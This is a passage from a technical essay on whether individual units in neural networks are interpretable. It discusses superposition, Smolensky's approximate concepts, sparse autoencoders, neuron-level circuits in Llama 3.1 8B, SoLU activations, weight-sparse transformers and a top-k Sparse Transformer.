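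Read alone, unit 4 means "at least two of x₂, x₃, x₄ and x₆", which the network does not need to compute. Its role is clear only to someone who knows both codes. Activations alone might not reveal the codes, so Adler and colleagues looked at which weights were positive, negative or zero. They found the predicted patterns much more often than would occur by chance, and the patterns emerged gradually during training. When there were too many formulas for their codes to fit into the layer, accuracy broke down, and the networks did not seem to have another method.

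This theory is compatible with superposition, since codes that overlap only slightly correspond to directions that are nearly at right angles. But it gives single units a more definite role, because the codes depend on a ReLU that acts on each unit separately, whereas the basic toy model works equally well after any rotation. Logical formulas are a favourable case because every feature is either true or false. It is still unclear how far such codes account for units in large image or language models.

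### What would separate the causes

The causes make different predictions about sharing.

| Cause | If there are more units than features | Which features share a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Sharing should disappear | Rare and less important ones that seldom occur together |
| Accident of the starting weights | Some sharing remains | Those that happened to collide, so a new start gives new groups |
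| Rotated axes | Sharing can remain | Any, and a single rotation separates them all |

The first prediction is the most decisive, but testing it requires knowing how many features there are. Researchers choose that number in a toy model, but no one knows it for InceptionV1 or GPT-2. Zimmermann and colleagues found that units were no easier to interpret in larger vision networks. That would count against superposition if the number of features stayed the same, but a larger network may represent more features.

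The second prediction is easier to test, by training the same network from several random starts and checking whether the same unrelated features share units each time. Finding dogs and cars sharing units in one network does not settle the question, because superposition favours pairing features that seldom occur together, and accidental pairings of such features are also the most likely to survive training, since they do the least harm.

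*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that methods such as sparse autoencoders can recover interpretable features even without superposition, so their success does not show that superposition causes units to be polysemantic. Some units in language models may also only seem polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of superposition confuse a unit that responds to several concepts with one that responds to a single word with several senses. For example, a unit that is active for "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money has two meanings by these measures, even though one word is enough to describe it.

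### Definite features and Smolensky's approximate concepts

Superposition is a type of distributed representation, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) says, and Smolensky's hypothesis about concepts also describes one. On either view, we should expect many single units to have no simple description.

They differ on whether the patterns are definite. In the toy model, a feature has one direction, which is the same on every input. Smolensky thought that a concept has no such fixed pattern, and explained why with an example from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Take the pattern for a cup with coffee and subtract the pattern for a cup without coffee. What remains should represent coffee. With fixed directions, it does:

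(cup + coffee) − cup = coffee

Replacing the cup with a can gives exactly the same answer. In Smolensky's version, the remainder includes features such as brown liquid touching porcelain, which belong to coffee in a cup but not to coffee in a can. The coffee patterns are similar enough to have similar effects, but none of them is the pattern for coffee. Smolensky called the division of the whole into cup and coffee "quite approximate".

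The word "approximate" therefore means different things in the two views. When A and B are both active in the triangle, the network recovers each as 0.5 instead of the correct value of 1. For Smolensky, the exact description is in terms of units and weights, and descriptions in terms of concepts only approximate it, much as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. On his view, "coffee" has no correct value that the network recovers badly.

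*Toy Models of Superposition* almost reverses this order. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a trained network is a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own unit. One of their working definitions of a feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a unit. On this view, the exact description is in terms of features, and the actual network's units are a compressed and somewhat damaged version of it. This brings back a local code, but only in the imagined larger network. The features need not be concepts that people consciously use, so many could still be as fine-grained as Smolensky expected.

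Results from the toy model do not show which of the two views is correct, because the model's input is already a list of separate features. They show what a network does with definite features, but not whether photographs or sentences contain them. A more direct test would be to apply Pylyshyn's subtraction in a trained language model to coffee in a cup, a can and a spilt puddle, and compare the remainders. If the remainders pointed in nearly the same direction, that would be evidence for a definite coffee feature.

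If the representation of coffee differed between contexts, a defender of superposition could add one feature for coffee in a cup and another for coffee in a can. Enough such additions would fit any result, and a description that needs a new feature for every context is hard to distinguish from Smolensky's. The claim that features are definite can therefore be tested only if its defenders say beforehand how many features they will allow, or which contexts a feature must cover.

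## Neuron circuits and networks trained to have readable units, 2022–2026

If a network represents more features than it has units, reading the units one at a time will mostly fail. Many researchers drew this conclusion around 2023 and turned to the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. Researchers using this method must choose how many features to allow. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried from 512 to 131,072 features on a language model with a single layer of 512 hidden units. One of those units responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

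The autoencoder rewrites the layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalizes both the error of the reconstruction and the sum of the fᵢ, so only a few features are active at a time.

One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated 162 features and units without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation, because the top examples alone can mislead. The median rating for features was 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. The median rating for units was 0, meaning that Jermyn could form no hypothesis about the unit. In another test, Anthropic's model Claude used a short explanation of a feature or unit to judge which words that feature or unit made more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent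 for units, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

The gap is large, but one person made the ratings, and they cover only one very small model. Superposition should be especially severe in a layer of only 512 units that handles all kinds of text, so units in larger models may be more readable. The features also missed part of what the layer does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with a reconstruction from 4,096 features, the model kept 79 per cent of the layer's improvement in prediction.

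### Tracing an answer to single units

A circuit is a set of components and connections that produces a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier work on circuits had dismissed hidden units too soon. That work had compared autoencoder features with the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output, where no nonlinearity acts, rather than with the hidden units inside the layer. It had also estimated each component's effect with a noisy method, which Arora and colleagues replaced with one called RelP.

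1. Take two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measure how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". Call this preference m.
2. Give each unit the score (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a, where a and a′ are its activations on the two inputs. The second factor estimates how much m changes as the unit's activation changes.
3. To calculate that factor, treat the model as linear near the first input, by holding its attention weights, normalization factors and the gates in its nonlinearities at their current values.
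4. Keep the units with the highest scores, set all the others to their average activations, and check whether the original model still prefers the right verb.

The last step tests whether the circuit is sufficient. Arora and colleagues also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit's units to their average values to see whether the preference disappeared.

They used Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with about 459,000 hidden units, and four types of sentence, including ones like "The secretaries near the cars have". They counted a unit separately at each position in the sentence. About 100 units were enough to control the choice of verb, and with about 200, both tests gave nearly perfect results. Circuits of hidden units were about a hundredth the size of circuits built from the layers' output coordinates, and about as small as circuits of autoencoder features. The result also held when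 they scored the units on single sentences, without pairing each with a contrasting one.

The hundredfold difference is further evidence that the hidden units' axes are special, because output coordinates have no privileged basis. Rotating the hidden layer itself would be a cleaner test. Units also have a practical advantage over features, since they are the model's actual activations and so have no reconstruction error.

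The units in a small circuit may each have more than one meaning, because the method selects them for their effect on one choice in a narrow set of sentences. It would select a unit that favours "are" after plural subjects even if that unit also responded to chemical formulas elsewhere. Testing the every-unit claim requires checking each of the 200 units on a broad collection of text, as Huang and colleagues did for GPT-2 XL. The circuit result fits the joint-use claim better, because Llama's choice of verb depends on a hundred or more units, whereas removing one unit from Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM lowered its accuracy to chance on some sentences.

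### From Dallas to Austin

In the second case study, Arora and colleagues examined how the version of Llama trained to follow instructions answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They found 257 units with high scores for this question, picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted those into six groups.

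| Group | Units | Some of the descriptions | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| State | 6 | Statehood | No |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | – | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | All include the word "capital" | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" | Yes |

Steering here means multiplying a group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. The resulting changes matched the groups' names. For instance, suppressing the Texas units made the model name the capitals of other states. The six categories are the same ones that researchers at Anthropic had found in a different model using learned features.

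The names describe the groups better than the individual units. Neither of the two "Dallas" units has a description specifically about Dallas, and one of the "Austin" units apparently has more to do with spelling. Units for Houston and for places in Texas can together identify Dallas, much as overlapping circles locate a dot in coarse coding. The readable account also covers only 23 hand-picked units, 9 per cent of those the method found in the circuit.

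One unit in layer 23 has the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Arora and colleagues scaled its activation between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 questions in their set. For most questions, they could change the model's answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that the model uses the unit in a way that matches its description.

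The swapping test that Huang and colleagues ran on GPT-2 XL would probably have missed this unit, because a unit that signals "name the capital" should activate about as strongly for Dallas as for Chicago. The unit seems to control what kind of answer the model gives, while other units determine which state the answer concerns. Arora and colleagues did not report what the unit does in texts unrelated to capitals.

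### Features made of groups of units

Shafran and colleagues took a position between single units and freely learned directions. They recorded a feed-forward layer's activations on many tokens as a table A, with a row for each unit and a column for each token, and approximated it as a product:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, made from a small group of units that tend to be active together. Y has no negative entries and gives each feature's strength on each token, so a researcher can look up which words activated a feature.

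In Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller Google model, amplifying these features moved the generated text towards the intended concept more effectively than amplifying autoencoder features did. GPT-4o-mini judged the texts, and its scores agreed well with human scores on a sample of 50. The method has so far produced only a few hundred features per layer, far fewer than autoencoders usually learn.

The features for the seven days of the week shared a core of units, and each day also had some units of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the model's scores for all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Sunday's own units raised the score for "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the other six by 0.4 to 2.0. The separation was imperfect, since Thursday's units also slightly favoured "Wednesday".

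Sejnowski and Rosenberg suspected in 1987 that the stable properties of a network lie in groups of units, but they did not show that any group had a function of its own. The weekday experiment shows such a function in one model. It provides less evidence about individual units, because Shafran and colleagues amplified each group as a whole. A unit in the core might represent "day of the week" by itself, or it might belong to several unrelated groups and have a clear role only in combination with other units.

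### An activation function that favours single units

Researchers can also change how they build a network so that its units become easier to read, as Dawson's group had done with value units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function of a transformer's hidden units to

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns a layer's inputs into positive shares that add up to 1, and an input much larger than the others gets nearly all of the total. Multiplying each input by its share leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature represented by one unit therefore keeps most of its size, while one spread over many units shrinks greatly.

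The team compared these models with ordinary ones at five sizes, taking 60 random units from each model. A rater who did not know which model a unit came from spent a minute or two looking at the examples that activated it most, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of ordinary units and 60 per cent of SoLU units were rated interpretable. In the largest models, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the figures were 33 and 42 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance with samples of this size.

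The 35 per cent figure is useful in its own right because few studies have counted readable units in a random sample from ordinary language models. It supports the typical-unit claim, although the raters might have found meaning in more units if they had looked longer. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the measure because it could also overcount readable units, since a unit with one meaning at the top of its activation range may have others lower down.

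### Features hidden by normalization

On its own, SoLU made the models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered nearly all of this loss by adding a normalization step after it, which gives each layer's activations the same average and spread. But this step undoes some of SoLU's effect. If a feature gives eight units the inputs (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), SoLU shrinks the ones to 0.18, and normalization then turns the pattern into four values of 1 and four of −1. Normalizing the original inputs gives the same result, so the spread-out feature reaches the next layer at full strength even though it looks negligible to someone reading the SoLU activations.

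Some evidence suggests that the models used this route. One unit seemed to respond to "left" and "right", and a researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, many more examples failed to fit after normalization than before it. The researcher did not sort the examples blind, so the evidence is informal. It suggests that the 60 per cent count covers only the features that SoLU leaves visible, and that the models carry others in a form harder to study than before.

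Bricken and colleagues later abandoned the architectural approach and used a simple calculation to explain why. Suppose a network has one unit that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own word. If the unit is on only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the unit is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The polysemantic unit gives the lower loss, even though a single unit leaves no room for overlapping directions. In their experiments, units remained polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time.

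They concluded that no change of architecture would produce a fully monosemantic language model. But the calculation depends on the network having too few units. With four units, each kind of text could have its own unit, and the loss would fall to zero. Later designs therefore used far more units or far fewer connections.

### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a team at OpenAI trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every update. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. Each unit in such a model has only a few input and output connections, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many units.

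They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has two hidden units. One is positive on any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the point where the quotation has to close. Both units have a readable meaning, but neither alone supplies both the position and the type of the opening mark, which makes the circuit a very clear example of the joint-use claim.

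Gao and colleagues also checked whether the parts of the circuit kept their meanings over the whole range of training data, and found that only some did. The two units and the two attention channels they feed have 41 connections to the rest of the network. This task uses only nine of them, so these parts could easily have other roles.

Another circuit, which measures how deeply lists are nested, allowed researchers to predict a mistake. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text, so a longer list should dilute the signal and make the model output the wrong ending. The full model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a surprising mistake is stronger evidence for the explanation than fitting the examples it was based on.

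Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run. At a fixed size, removing more weights made the models easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Larger models improved in both respects, but the team could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, unlike the weights in ordinary models.

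### Eight active units at a time

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited activations instead of weights. Their model has five layers of 8,192 hidden units and learned to predict short children's stories. For each token, only the eight most active units in each layer keep their values, and the rest become zero.

GPT-4o-mini described what activated each unit, then used the description to predict which of 20 new examples would activate it. The interpretability scores are the results of this test, averaged over 100 randomly chosen units.

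| Network | Units per layer | Limit on active units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | None | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, equally good at prediction | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, equally wide | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Guessing would score 0.5. If GPT-4o-mini guessed whenever it could not identify the answer, it identified about 73 per cent of the answers for the Sparse Transformer and 21 per cent for the ordinary network with the same predictive ability. The width of the layer explains only a small part of the difference. As with earlier automatic scores, the examples where the unit is inactive may be too easy to expose a description that is slightly too broad. But the researchers also examined 20 random units at several levels of activation and found a specific concept for every one, such as loud noises or the moral at the end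 of a story.

This is the strongest evidence so far that the typical-unit claim does not hold for all networks, because the units were a random sample and the model learned from real text. It also shows that Bricken and colleagues' pessimism about sparse architectures was at least partly premature. However, children's stories may contain few enough features for 8,192 units to cover, and the researchers themselves say a model this small cannot represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world.

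To have readable units, the model needed eight times as many units per layer as an ordinary network with the same loss. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that the loss roughly followed 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015, where M is the number of units per layer divided by 256 and K is the number allowed to be active. By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many units to keep the loss the same. Nobody has tested whether the formula holds for large models.

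Given the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 units reproduces 95 per cent of that probability, and removing those units cuts it to about a fifth. Some of the 11 respond to particular words, others to a hungry character or a name, and the last ones promote "eat". Reversing the hunger unit's activation and multiplying it by five made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 units or fewer were enough, with a median of 12. Each of these circuits explains a single prediction, which is easier than explaining a whole type of sentence, as Arora and colleagues did.

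### How many meanings fit in one ordinary unit?

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 units to imitate one of the sparse layers. Because they could already interpret the sparse units, they could see how the smaller layer combined them. Each sparse unit corresponded mainly to about 20 ordinary ones, and each ordinary unit drew on about 150 sparse ones. One ordinary unit combined separate sparse units that predict body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

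The figure of 150 depends on how they measured the mixing. They averaged the ordinary units' activations over the tokens on which a given sparse unit was active. Since seven other sparse units may be active on the same token, some of the 150 ordinary units may correspond to those instead. The same problem affects their finding that sparse units that are often active together share ordinary units. Two sparse units that are active on the same tokens will have similar averages whatever the ordinary layer does, so this finding may not contradict the toy model of superposition, in which features that occur together tend to stay apart. The ordinary layer's weights are better evidence of mixing. They resembled a weighted average of the corresponding sparse units' weights, with a similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled units.

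The readable layer also let Korznikov and colleagues check what a sparse autoencoder recovers. They gave the autoencoder as many features as the layer had units, and the same limit of eight active at a time. The feature closest to each unit's output direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.465 with it, where 1 would be a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a layer fairly well from directions that differ from the layer's own, even when the layer's own directions belong to single units with clear meanings.

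### Meaning in the whole pattern

In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) doubts that learned features are basic parts of meaning. Grindrod argues that strips cut from printed words can also be used to rebuild many words, yet the strips are not parts of what those words mean. Grindrod defends holism, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to one another, and treats features as further members of that network.

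Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. The text describes a pattern of activity without assigning a meaning to any individual unit. The company says plain-language descriptions of a model's workings make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning.
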